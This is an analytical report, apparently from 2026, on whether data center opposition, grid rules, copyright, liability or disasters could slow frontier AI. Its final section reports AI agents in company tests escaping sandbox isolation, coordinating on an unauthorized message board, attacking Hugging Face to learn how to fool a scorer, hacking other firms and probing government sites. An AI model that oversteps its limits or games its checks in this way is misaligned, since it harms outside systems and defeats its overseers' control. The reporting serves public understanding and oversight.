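The totals in news reports vary because research groups count different things. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* found that local opposition had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in three months. That total counts a project delayed by a few months the same as one that never gets built. In the second quarter, the total fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

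Relae, a climate consultancy, counts only data center projects that opposition has stopped. It found 16 in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier (Johnson, 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*). *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) puts the investment halted that quarter at $64 billion. Heatmap Pro, a research service, found 25 cancellations in 2025, up from six in 2024, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026).

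| Source | Period | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed by local opposition | 75 projects, about $130 billion |
| TechSpot, on Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed by local opposition | 45 projects, $68 billion |
| Johnson, on Relae | July–September 2026 | Stopped by local opposition | 16 projects |
| Gizmodo, on Heatmap Pro | 2025 | Canceled because of local opposition | 25 projects, at least 4.7 gigawatts |

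These totals do not measure how much computing capacity developers have lost. A developer may propose several sites and build on only one, and many announced projects have no financing, equipment or customer.

The research firm SemiAnalysis uses permit filings and satellite images to forecast datacenter capacity at each site. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) wrote in June that the firm's forecast for the end of 2026 had moved in six months by about 1% for sites that the largest cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for sites that other developers build and rent out. If those changes were all reductions, the formula gives a delay of about four days for the first group and under three weeks for the second. They also noted that Maine had less than 5 megawatts planned when its legislature voted for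 a ban. SemiAnalysis sells these forecasts, so it has a reason to defend them, and the article came out before New York's moratorium.

The energy research firm Currence is much more pessimistic. It estimated that 30–50% of the large-scale data center capacity due in 2026 would be late, according to *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026). If total capacity grows 2.5-fold in a year, that year's additions make up 60% of the year-end total. If 30–50% of them were late, developers would be 18–30% short, a delay of roughly two and a half to five months.

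That range is probably too high as an estimate of what opposition can do. It includes delays caused by slow construction and power shortages, and late sites eventually open. Currence counted only about 5 gigawatts under construction, as did Sightline Climate. Knuhtsen and colleagues say the two largest cloud companies alone are building more than that. Sightline had also found more delays than cancellations. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported in February that Sightline's database had only nine canceled projects, while more than a quarter of the 110 projects due in 2025 had been late.

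Data center construction has kept growing despite the opposition. Capacity under construction in the main North American markets rose 24.8% in a year to a record 7,481 megawatts in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the real estate firm CBRE reported in Data Center Frontier's *CBRE*. Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* found in October that construction starts were still increasing.

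Permitting can still delay a single important site by years. Oracle and the developer STACK planned a campus in New Mexico for Stargate, OpenAI's data center program, with operations starting in late 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect its first power in 2029. State officials ordered a public hearing on the campus's gas turbines after receiving about 7,155 comments. Oracle switched to fuel cells, but these needed a new gas pipeline, which the state refused to let cross its land. Federal regulators then opened a full review. The campus is delayed by more than two years, but the delay for OpenAI is far shorter because it has other sites.

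### Washington's efforts to speed up construction

The Trump administration wants data centers built faster. In June, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate electricity transmission, told six large grid operators to speed up data center connections, according to PYMNTS's *FERC Orders Grid Operators to Fast-Track Data Center Connections* (2026). The orders stopped short of what the administration wanted, according to *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026). But *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision* (Howland, 2026) reported that one commissioner warned FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act.

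PJM, the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, proposed sometimes cutting power to large users that had not brought enough new generation to match their demand. FERC rejected most of the plan in October, saying it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). In November, PJM proposed studying new power plants and large users together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). These changes could shorten the wait for electricity, but developers would still need local zoning approval.

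### Copyright

Copyright law could slow AI in two main ways. Damages could leave a developer too short of money to train its next model, or a court could order it to destroy a model built from infringing copies. Neither has happened to a leading American developer.

*Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action by authors, came closest to slowing AI. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books was fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. But he ruled that the exception did not cover keeping a library of millions of pirated books. Anthropic settled that September for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. It agreed to destroy the pirated files but kept its models.

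The $1.5 billion settlement was slightly more than Anthropic's revenue for that quarter, $1.4 billion. At the $17 billion a quarter that Fortune reported for the same period of 2026, Anthropic would take in that much in about eight days. A trial could have cost far more. The maximum for willful infringement is $150,000 per work, or $75 billion for 500,000 books, which is over 13 years of revenue at the company's 2025 pace. Even a fraction of that might have ended frontier training at Anthropic. At its 2026 pace, $75 billion would be about 13 months of revenue, so damages of that size threaten the company less as it grows.

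Other judges were less certain that training is lawful. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta* because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. But he wrote that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, in February 2025, Judge Stephanos Bibas rejected a fair use defense from Ross, a start-up that had used a rival's legal summaries to build a search tool. Ross had already closed in 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit.

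If appeals courts adopted the stricter view, developers would have to buy licenses and might have to retrain some models, which could take several months. But copyright cases move much more slowly than AI development. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, when GPT-4 was the company's best model. An order to destroy a model that old would not delay OpenAI's current models much. The largest companies could also pay for licenses that a start-up or university could not afford.

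### Liability and insurance

A company that expects to be held liable for injuries has a financial reason to test a product longer or withhold it, even if no regulator requires it to.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, following Florida's suit in June. According to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, they allege that the company falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI, which also faces more than a dozen private suits, says it has built strong protections for young users. If the states win, OpenAI would probably have to make payments, add warnings and age checks, and change the chatbot. These remedies would affect what the public can use more than what OpenAI can train.

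California's suit, filed on November 16, bears more directly on frontier development. The Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* that the state alleges inadequate safeguards made the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents foreseeable. If the state won, a judge could order stronger controls on OpenAI's unreleased models. A court could issue a temporary order within weeks, but a final judgment would probably take years.

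Liability has helped shrink an American industry before. Manufacturers of small aircraft delivered about 17,800 planes in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. Cessna stopped making most of its piston-engine planes in 1986 and blamed the cost of lawsuits, though a recession and expensive fuel also hurt demand. In 1994, Congress barred most suits over aircraft more than 18 years old, and Cessna resumed production. AI companies could ask for similar protection if lawsuits began to threaten them.

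Insurers have started to limit their exposure to AI. In late 2025, AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy language for American insurers, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. A hospital or law firm without coverage may decide not to use a chatbot, while an AI developer with tens of billions of dollars in revenue can set money aside for claims. Exclusions may therefore slow AI adoption and reduce developers' income before they affect training runs.

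### Moving elsewhere and using chips better

Developers can avoid a local moratorium most easily by building in another state. In April, the Texas grid operator was assessing large users' requests for more than 410 gigawatts, almost five times the state's record demand. Knuhtsen and colleagues consider about 311 gigawatts of this phantom data center demand, but the rest is still about eight times the 12 gigawatts that data centers had requested in New York.

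AI companies can also build abroad, because training doesn't need to happen near customers. OpenAI, for example, announced a one-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. But moving takes time, since a data center can take more than four years from buying land to opening. The US government also controls exports of advanced chips, so it could block some moves if it wanted a slowdown. Opposition to data centers is spreading abroad as well. TechSpot reported that Data Center Watch now follows campaigns in Europe, Australia and South Africa.

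Developers short of chips can look for ways to train with fewer. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, better methods multiply what each chip can do by about 2.8 a year. Combined with 2.5-fold annual growth in computing capacity, they increase effective capacity roughly sevenfold a year, and a lasting 20% shortfall causes a delay of about six weeks instead of three months. But researchers also need chips to test better methods, so a shortage would slow that work too, and the true delay probably falls somewhere between the two figures.

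### Who would run short first

Frontier training would probably be among the last uses to suffer from a shortage. Customers had already leased 80.4% of the capacity under construction in CBRE's main markets, which leaves little for smaller developers without long contracts. A leading company can also raise prices or tighten limits on its chatbot and give the freed chips to its researchers. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's 2024 computing budget went to research, and that only a minority of that research spending went to the final training runs of released models. OpenAI could therefore have protected its main training run by cutting back elsewhere.

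Rules with a size threshold could slow frontier AI more than smaller projects. New York's 50-megawatt limit spares small sites, while the largest operating AI data center had about 946 megawatts of computing equipment in September, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. A national limit like New York's would affect frontier AI much more than the state's does, particularly if it also covered expansions of existing sites.

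### A coalition against data centers

The data center movement appeals to people who want to slow AI because it already exists. Data Center Watch has identified 843 opposition groups in 49 states, and one petition against a project in Tennessee drew more than 500,000 signatures. Concern about AI itself motivates some of these activists, as Bernard notes, so an alliance is plausible. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill is an attempt to build one, combining protections for communities and workers with AI safety laws.

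The critics think the effort is badly aimed. Bernard doubts that studies, modest rules and smaller tax breaks will slow construction much, and found almost no concern about AI products in the state bills. Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that opposition mostly stops speculative projects and rarely stops funded ones that are under way. A moratorium also treats a data center for hospital records much like one for frontier training unless the law distinguishes between them, and it does nothing about a dangerous model that already exists.

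The coalition may also break up if companies meet the local demands. Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a voluntary promise to keep the cost of powering data centers off household bills, was expected to have 23 governors' signatures by late July (Rowe, 2026, *WATCH LIVE*). Patrizio reported that projects that would generate some or all of their own power already account for nearly half of announced capacity. Residents whose bills stop rising have less reason to keep fighting, and meeting their demands would not limit the size of the models companies train.

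## When have disasters abruptly changed how a technology is regulated?

Governments have sometimes restricted a technology within days or months of a disaster, usually by using an existing law or passing a bill already drafted. In 1962, President Kennedy signed a strict drug law 87 days after a newspaper reported how narrowly Americans had escaped a drug that caused birth defects. In 2011, three days after a tsunami wrecked a nuclear plant in Japan, Germany ordered its oldest reactors to shut down. Many other disasters have led to little more than hearings.

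### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug law

US Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the drug industry in 1959 because he thought medicines cost too much. The law at the time required companies to show that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. His bill, introduced in April 1961, would have tightened control of drug testing. According to the medical news site MDedge, it would also have let competitors sell a patented drug after three years in return for royalties. Drug companies, the American Medical Association and many medical researchers opposed it.

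The Kennedy administration had other priorities. Wilbur Cohen, who managed its health legislation, recalled in the National Library of Medicine's *Wilbur J. Cohen* (1974) that the patent question was "problem number 37". By April 1962, a Senate subcommittee had cut most of the patent provisions. Probably after that, Kennedy suggested a deal with Kefauver on patents, and Cohen told him it wouldn't win a single extra vote. In June, without telling Kefauver, administration officials, Senate staff and a drug industry lawyer agreed on amendments that weakened the rest of the bill. Kefauver denounced the "secret meeting" in a speech on the Senate floor, and the bill seemed likely to fail.

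Meanwhile, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was keeping thalidomide off the American market under the old law. John Swann, the agency's historian, explains how in FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*. In September 1960, the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell the drug, a sedative that doctors abroad also gave for morning sickness. The application went to Frances Kelsey, who had joined the agency about a month earlier. She sent it back as incomplete because it would have taken effect after 60 days if the FDA did nothing. She thought the evidence read more like testimonials than clinical research. After a British medical journal linked the drug to nerve damage, she asked for proof that it was safe in pregnancy. Merrell complained to her superiors, who supported her.

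In late 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia independently connected thalidomide to a wave of babies born with missing or shortened limbs. The drug caused 8,000 to 10,000 cases of birth defects worldwide. Germany withdrew it, but most Americans still knew nothing about it eight months later, according to Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?*. Senator Estes Kefauver and his staff then leaked the story of Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who had refused to approve the drug, to The Washington Post, which put it on the front page on July 15, 1962. The reporter, Morton Mintz, wrote that she had prevented "what could have been an appalling American tragedy", as he recalls in *Morton Mintz, NF ’64*.

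Alarm grew when Americans learned that Merrell had given thalidomide pills to more than 1,000 doctors, supposedly for testing. Between 15,000 and 20,000 patients had received them, including over 600 pregnant women. Doctors counted 17 affected babies in the United States, about seven of them born to parents who had brought the drug from abroad. Kennedy's *Letter to the Chairman, Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (1962), dated August 3, enclosed amendments to strengthen the bill. Both houses passed the bill unanimously, and Kennedy signed it on October 10.

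FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* lists the main changes:

- Companies had to prove that a drug worked, using well-controlled studies.
- A company could no longer sell a drug just because the FDA had missed a deadline. It needed the agency's approval.
- People in drug trials had to give informed consent.
- The FDA had to go back and check whether drugs approved since 1938 were effective.
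- The FDA could set manufacturing standards, and it took control of prescription drug advertising.

The best-known of these changes, the requirement to prove that a drug is effective, would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. Congress adopted the requirement because it was already considering a bill on drug regulation when the news broke. Cohen pointed out that Congress could have settled for a bill saying "We're against thalidomide". Even after the disaster, Kefauver did not get everything he wanted. *Orphans in the Market* notes that most of the provisions meant to increase price competition were gone by the time the bill passed.

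Thalidomide harmed hundreds of children in Britain, far more than in the United States, but Britain took much longer to reform its drug rules. Officials had been quietly debating new rules, and in the 1960s companies began voluntarily submitting drugs to an expert committee. *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos* reports that a binding law, the 1968 Medicines Act, took effect only in 1971.

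The American safety rule that Kelsey used also followed a disaster. In 1937, a company sold a medicine dissolved in a chemical related to antifreeze. The company had tested the medicine's taste and color but not whether it was poisonous. It killed 105 people, according to *The Role of the Food and Drug Administration in Drug Development*. Drug bills had been stuck in Congress, and one became law in 1938.

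### Fukushima and Germany's reactors

Germany had decided to give up nuclear power well before Fukushima. A 2002 law banned new reactors and limited how much electricity each existing one could generate, based on an average life of 32 years (*After Fukushima*, BASE, the federal office for nuclear waste safety). In late 2010, Chancellor Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of 17 reactors by about 12 years each, or 196 years in total, according to *Climate policies after Fukushima* (Skea, Lechtenböhmer and Asuka, 2013).

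On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and its reactors overheated. On March 14, the German government announced a three-month moratorium, and the seven oldest reactors shut down. An eighth was already offline, and none of the eight restarted. On June 30, the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, voted 513 to 79, with eight abstentions, to end nuclear power by 2022. Only the Left party opposed the bill, because it wanted to move faster, according to the German environment agency's *Bundestag beschließt Atomausstieg*. *German parliament backs nuclear exit by 2022* (2011) reported that the upper house approved the plan on July 8. The law that took effect in August canceled the 2010 extension of reactor lifetimes and restored the electricity production allowances set in 2002, so officials had few new rules to write.

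The German government's own tests showed that the country's reactors were highly robust against outside events and failures of safety systems. Electoral politics seems to have mattered more than evidence about safety. Novinite, citing the German news agency DPA, noted that Merkel had changed course just before important state elections. Her party lost Baden-Württemberg on March 27 after 58 years in power there, and the Greens took over the state government. *Understanding the German Nuclear Exit*, published by the Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is close to the Greens, quotes a historian who said Germany had the world's strongest anti-nuclear movement and strongest Green party.

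The moratorium's legal basis was weak. In 2013, a court ruled that the state of Hesse had acted unlawfully when it ordered the energy company RWE to shut down its Biblis plant. By then the August 2011 law had closed Biblis for good, so the ruling helped RWE claim damages but did not reopen the plant.

Other governments had the same information and made different choices. Britain's review attributed the accident to inadequate safety standards and a kind of event that is extremely unlikely in northern Europe, and the government went on planning new reactors. France and the United States changed little. Japan, where more than 150,000 people had left their homes, announced in September 2012 that it aimed to close all its reactors in the 2030s. The cabinet never fully adopted the plan, a new government dropped it, and reactors began restarting in 2015.

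Countries' dependence on nuclear power doesn't explain these choices. Skea and colleagues found that Britain needed it less than Japan did, yet was the only one of the three countries they studied that was firmly committed to building more nuclear plants.

### Other nuclear accidents, gene therapy and the 737 MAX

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down on March 28, 1979. Little radiation escaped, and nobody died. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued no new operating licenses for almost a year and then tightened its rules on training and equipment. It kept the plant's undamaged reactor closed until 1985. Regulators approved no new reactor construction from 1979 until 2012, but the accident was only part of the reason. Utilities had nearly stopped ordering reactors before the accident because costs were rising and electricity demand was growing more slowly than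 they had expected.

The explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine on April 26, 1986, led Italy to abandon nuclear power. In November 1987, Italians approved three measures against it, each with between 72% and 81% of the vote. The country's last reactors closed by 1990. A later government planned to build new ones, but 94% of voters rejected the plan in June 2011, three months after the Fukushima accident. Chernobyl's remaining reactors kept running, the last of them until 2000.

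Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer in a gene-therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania, died on September 17, 1999, four days after doctors injected him with a modified virus. In January 2000, the FDA halted human trials at the university's gene-therapy institute after finding that researchers had broken safety rules, and the university later ended human trials at the institute. Research elsewhere continued under closer monitoring. The FDA did not approve a gene therapy for an inherited disease until 2017, though scientific setbacks account for much of that delay.

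Aviation regulators responded fastest, but only after a second disaster. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told airlines how pilots should respond to the suspected fault and let the plane keep flying. Another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019, killing 157. China grounded the plane the next day, European regulators on March 12, and the United States on March 13. The FAA cleared the plane to fly again in November 2020, and Congress tightened the rules for certifying aircraft that December.

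### Disasters followed by little or slow change

In 2017, hackers stole personal data, including Social Security numbers, on about 147 million people from the credit bureau Equifax by exploiting a flaw for which a fix was already available. The next year, Congress made it free for people to freeze their credit reports, but it passed no general data-security law. Equifax agreed in 2019 to pay at least $575 million, but the rules for other companies stayed mostly the same.

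The COVID-19 pandemic killed millions of people and led to a long dispute over experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Some scientists and officials suspect the virus escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, while others think it spread from animals. In May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak began, President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for the riskiest experiments while officials wrote new rules.

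Much smaller incidents had led to a pause before. In 2014, American government laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room. Nobody fell ill, but that October the government stopped funding some experiments on influenza and two other viruses. The pause lasted until December 2017.

| Disaster | Response | Time to response | How long it lasted |
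|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide, United States | Drug approval law | 87 days after the press story | Still in force |
| Three Mile Island | Pause in operating licenses | Almost immediate | Almost a year |
| Chernobyl, Italy | Referendum against nuclear power | 18 months | Reactors never reopened |
| Gelsinger's death | Halt to one institute's trials | 4 months | Permanent at that institute |
| 737 MAX crashes | US grounding | 3 days after the second crash | 20 months |
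| Fukushima, Germany | Reactor closures | 3 days | Permanent |
| Equifax breach | Free credit freezes | 8 months | Still in force |
| COVID-19 | Pause in funding for risky research | More than 5 years | Until new rules are ready |

### Birkland's research on disasters and agendas

The political scientist Thomas Birkland, in *After Disaster*, compared the political effects of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. His definition of a focusing event is stricter than the everyday one. According to *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), the event must be sudden, fairly rare, and harmful or a sign of harm to come. The harm must be concentrated in one place or group, and the public and officials must learn of the event at almost the same time. Birkland calls such events "potential" focusing events because nobody can know in advance how much attention they will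 attract.

Thalidomide meets that definition only because the public learned of the injuries suddenly, when Kefauver's staff leaked the story. The injuries had built up over years, and Kelsey knew about them months before the public did.

Birkland found that disasters change what officials discuss much more reliably than they change the law. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), he reported that most focusing events changed which issues dominated the agenda in their field. They could also mobilize interest groups, some trying to widen the debate and others to contain it. The effects depended on who was already organized. A community of scientists and engineers was ready with proposals after earthquakes, but there was much less of one for hurricanes. Environmental groups were ready when the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in March 1989. The spill broke a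 long deadlock in Congress, which passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990.

A law passed after a disaster may change little. DeLeo and colleagues note that many such laws simply give more money to existing programs. They also cite research suggesting that a single event seldom creates an opportunity for new policy, and that experience of the same problem has to accumulate first. The 737 MAX fits that pattern, since the United States grounded it only after the second crash. On bitterly divisive issues, such as school shootings, each side may use the public attention to promote its own explanation, and often no law passes.

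They judged COVID-19 a poor fit for the definition because it spread gradually, affected the whole world and did not surprise experts. It still dominated Congress and the news, but officials had not yet learned much from it that they could apply to similar threats.

### Testing the conditions

Five conditions come up often in explanations of why some disasters change policy: a ready proposal, a clear cause, visible victims, available substitutes, and weak or divided opponents. None of them fits every case.

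Disasters change regulation most readily when a proposal has already been drafted or a regulator already has the power to act. Kefauver had his drug bill, Germany had its 2002 nuclear phase-out law, and the FAA could already ground aircraft. But a drafted bill is not enough. Members of Congress had been introducing data-security bills for more than a decade before the Equifax breach, and they kept disagreeing about whether a federal law should override state ones. The AI bills drafted in 2026 would provide a ready proposal, but they face the same dispute over state laws.

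A disaster is also more likely to change regulation if its cause is clear, as the two pauses in virus research suggest. The 2014 accidents hurt nobody, but they were plainly the laboratories' fault, whereas no one could establish where COVID-19 came from. Still, governments can agree on the facts and blame different things. Britain blamed Fukushima on a freak wave and poor safety standards, while Germany treated it as evidence against nuclear power itself. Officials halt a whole technology only if they blame more than one careless operator. After Gelsinger's death, the FDA mostly blamed one institute, so the rest of the field could continue.

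Visible victims matter less than one might expect. Germany closed reactors after Fukushima, although the accident had injured nobody in Germany. After thalidomide, the United States passed its drug law faster than Britain did, although far fewer American children were affected. Time's *Medicine* (1962) attributed the American law to shock at thalidomide and to panic that "it might happen here", which suggests that fear of a similar disaster can prompt regulation even without victims at home. Most people affected by the Equifax breach, by contrast, never saw any harm they could trace to it.

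Governments can halt a technology more easily when substitutes exist, but substitutes alone don't lead them to do it. Patients had other sedatives in 1962, airlines had other planes in 2019, and Germany could burn more coal and import electricity. France got about three-quarters of its electricity from nuclear power and could not have closed its reactors as easily. But Britain also had alternatives to nuclear power and still planned new reactors.

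Opposition to regulation often weakens after a disaster, and sometimes it splits. Time magazine expected the 1962 US drug law to make little difference to the leading drug companies but to raise costs for weaker ones, which gave the industry less reason to fight it together. In Germany, Merkel's coalition had been the utilities' main ally, and when it turned against nuclear power after Fukushima, they had no large party left to defend them. After the Sandy Hook shooting, opponents of background checks kept their voters and their allies in the Senate, and the measure failed.

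### Choosing cases by outcome

Famous disasters are a biased sample, because people remember some of them, such as thalidomide, partly for the laws that followed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 disasters happen in fields where a reform bill is waiting, and ten of them lead to a law. A historian who studies only those ten cases will find a bill waiting every time and may conclude that a ready bill almost guarantees reform, when only 5% of the disasters with a bill waiting led to a law.

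Adding Equifax and COVID-19 reduces this bias only a little, since both are famous too. Hindsight also adds bias, because almost any industry has some proposal for reform in circulation, and historians are more likely to call it "ready" if it later passed. A fairer test would list every serious accident in an industry, judge the conditions before looking at the outcome, and then count how often the rules changed. Birkland's comparisons across many events of the same kind come closer to that than the cases here do. These cases can show that a rapid halt is possible and how one happens, but they can't be used to estimate the odds of one after the next disaster.

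### How long restrictions lasted and what they cost

The shorter halts usually ended once regulators approved specific fixes or new rules. The 737 MAX returned to service after Boeing changed the plane's flight-control software and pilots' training. The grounding cost the company about $20 billion. A restriction written into law is harder to remove. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine threatened Germany's energy supply, parliament let the last three reactors run only a few months longer, until April 15, 2023, according to BASE.

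The 1962 drug law has lasted more than 60 years, and economists still argue about its costs. Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that new drug introductions in the United States had fallen from about 40 a year before the law to about 16 a year after it. Critics replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and that other countries had seen one too. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* calls the law an example of "crisis-driven regulatory panic". It argues that animal testing gave false reassurance, since thalidomide does not cause birth defects in rats and mice. But the drug does cause them in rabbits, so tests on more species could have revealed the danger.

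Germany's nuclear phase-out has the most detailed cost estimates. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) put the cost to society at €3–8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution when power plants burned more fossil fuel. An earlier version (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019) estimated about $12 billion a year and found that coal and imports had replaced most of the lost electricity. Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) quotes their finding that more than 70% of the $12 billion came from 1,100 extra deaths a year. That is roughly $8 million per death, so the total depends heavily on the value placed on a life. In 2021, the government agreed to pay the utilities about €2.4 billion in compensation.

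Both versions of the study concluded that the phase-out cost far more than it saved by reducing the risk of a nuclear accident. Jarvis and colleagues suggest that biases in how people judge risk may help explain the decision. The victims of a German reactor accident would have been identifiable, unlike the people who died because power plants burned more coal.

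## Have the AI incidents of 2026 made a slowdown more likely, and what would?

The AI incidents of 2026 made companies more willing to interrupt their own training, but they have not yet led to a law that limits the pace of AI development. They are the best test so far of whether people act after a warning shot, an AI incident serious enough to reveal a danger but not so severe that it prevents a response. OpenAI halted some of its training twice in three months. Public opinion on the pace of AI hardly changed, and President Trump said in late September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

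### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could attack software. It reduced their usual safeguards for the tests but intended to isolate each AI agent from the internet and from the other agents. The agents got around both restrictions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

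Many of the agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that they were trying to get past a check that the company's scorer didn't perform, so the attack didn't improve their scores. Some agents noted that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway, while others declined to take part.

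METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could redact nonpublic information, but METR said the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report noted otherwise.

OpenAI missed early signs of the problem. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July didn't know how significant that sighting was. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents on July 20 and said so publicly the next day.

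OpenAI then quarantined the model mainly responsible and froze much of its research that let models run code or use the internet. On August 18, it said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. (In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error from rewards.) Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Sixteen days later, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, built on its largest training run ever, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

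The new monitoring could delay OpenAI more than the pause did. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. If all of OpenAI's work were monitored, the company could do about 17% less with the same chips. That would put OpenAI about ten weeks behind if computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year. The actual delay must be shorter, because OpenAI monitors only part of its work.

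### Other incidents from July to October

About a week after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced that its models had also broken into real computer systems during tests, and both companies paused some evaluations, PBS reported. By September 9, Anthropic had disclosed four such cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) says that the company had told the models they were in a simulation, but that a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Meta confirmed a similar incident in August, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. The Indian Express reported one at Google in September, in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*.

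Government testers saw some of the same behavior. The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorized actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests, including attempts to create fake online identities, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

OpenAI's new controls failed on September 20, when an agent in a training run reached a public chatbot service on the live internet. The company stopped that run. It later paused all training, evaluation and other tool use for its most capable models until it had fixed the gap and retested the system, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that this wider pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions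 on federal websites during the summer. The agents did not appear to have disclosed any nonpublic information.

On September 29, Stanciuc (2026) reported that OpenAI had cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after it failed safety tests, including tests of honesty (*OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). By November 17, Epoch AI was publishing results for a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). OpenAI did make one lasting change, which was to have its most advanced models use a stored copy of the web during training instead of the live internet (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*).

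October's scare was about how people might use AI. On October 21, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that researchers had found with the help of OpenAI and Google models. The Next Web covered the fixes in *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem*. Five days after the fixes, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported successful attacks only on a researcher's decoy servers. The flaws were in ordinary software and AI helped defenders find them, so the episode is at least as strong an argument for faster patching as for slowing AI.

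### Jacob Coxon's resignation

The event that got the most attention was a resignation, not a case of a model misbehaving. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic, quit and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Fortune (2026) counted more than 150 million views of his post within about two days. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million. Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had drawn about 1 million in its first 48 hours.

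Coxon's argument was much like theirs, but he had more support and more credibility. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Coxon also told Axios in *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before his shares would have vested, which made it harder to call his warning a sales pitch.

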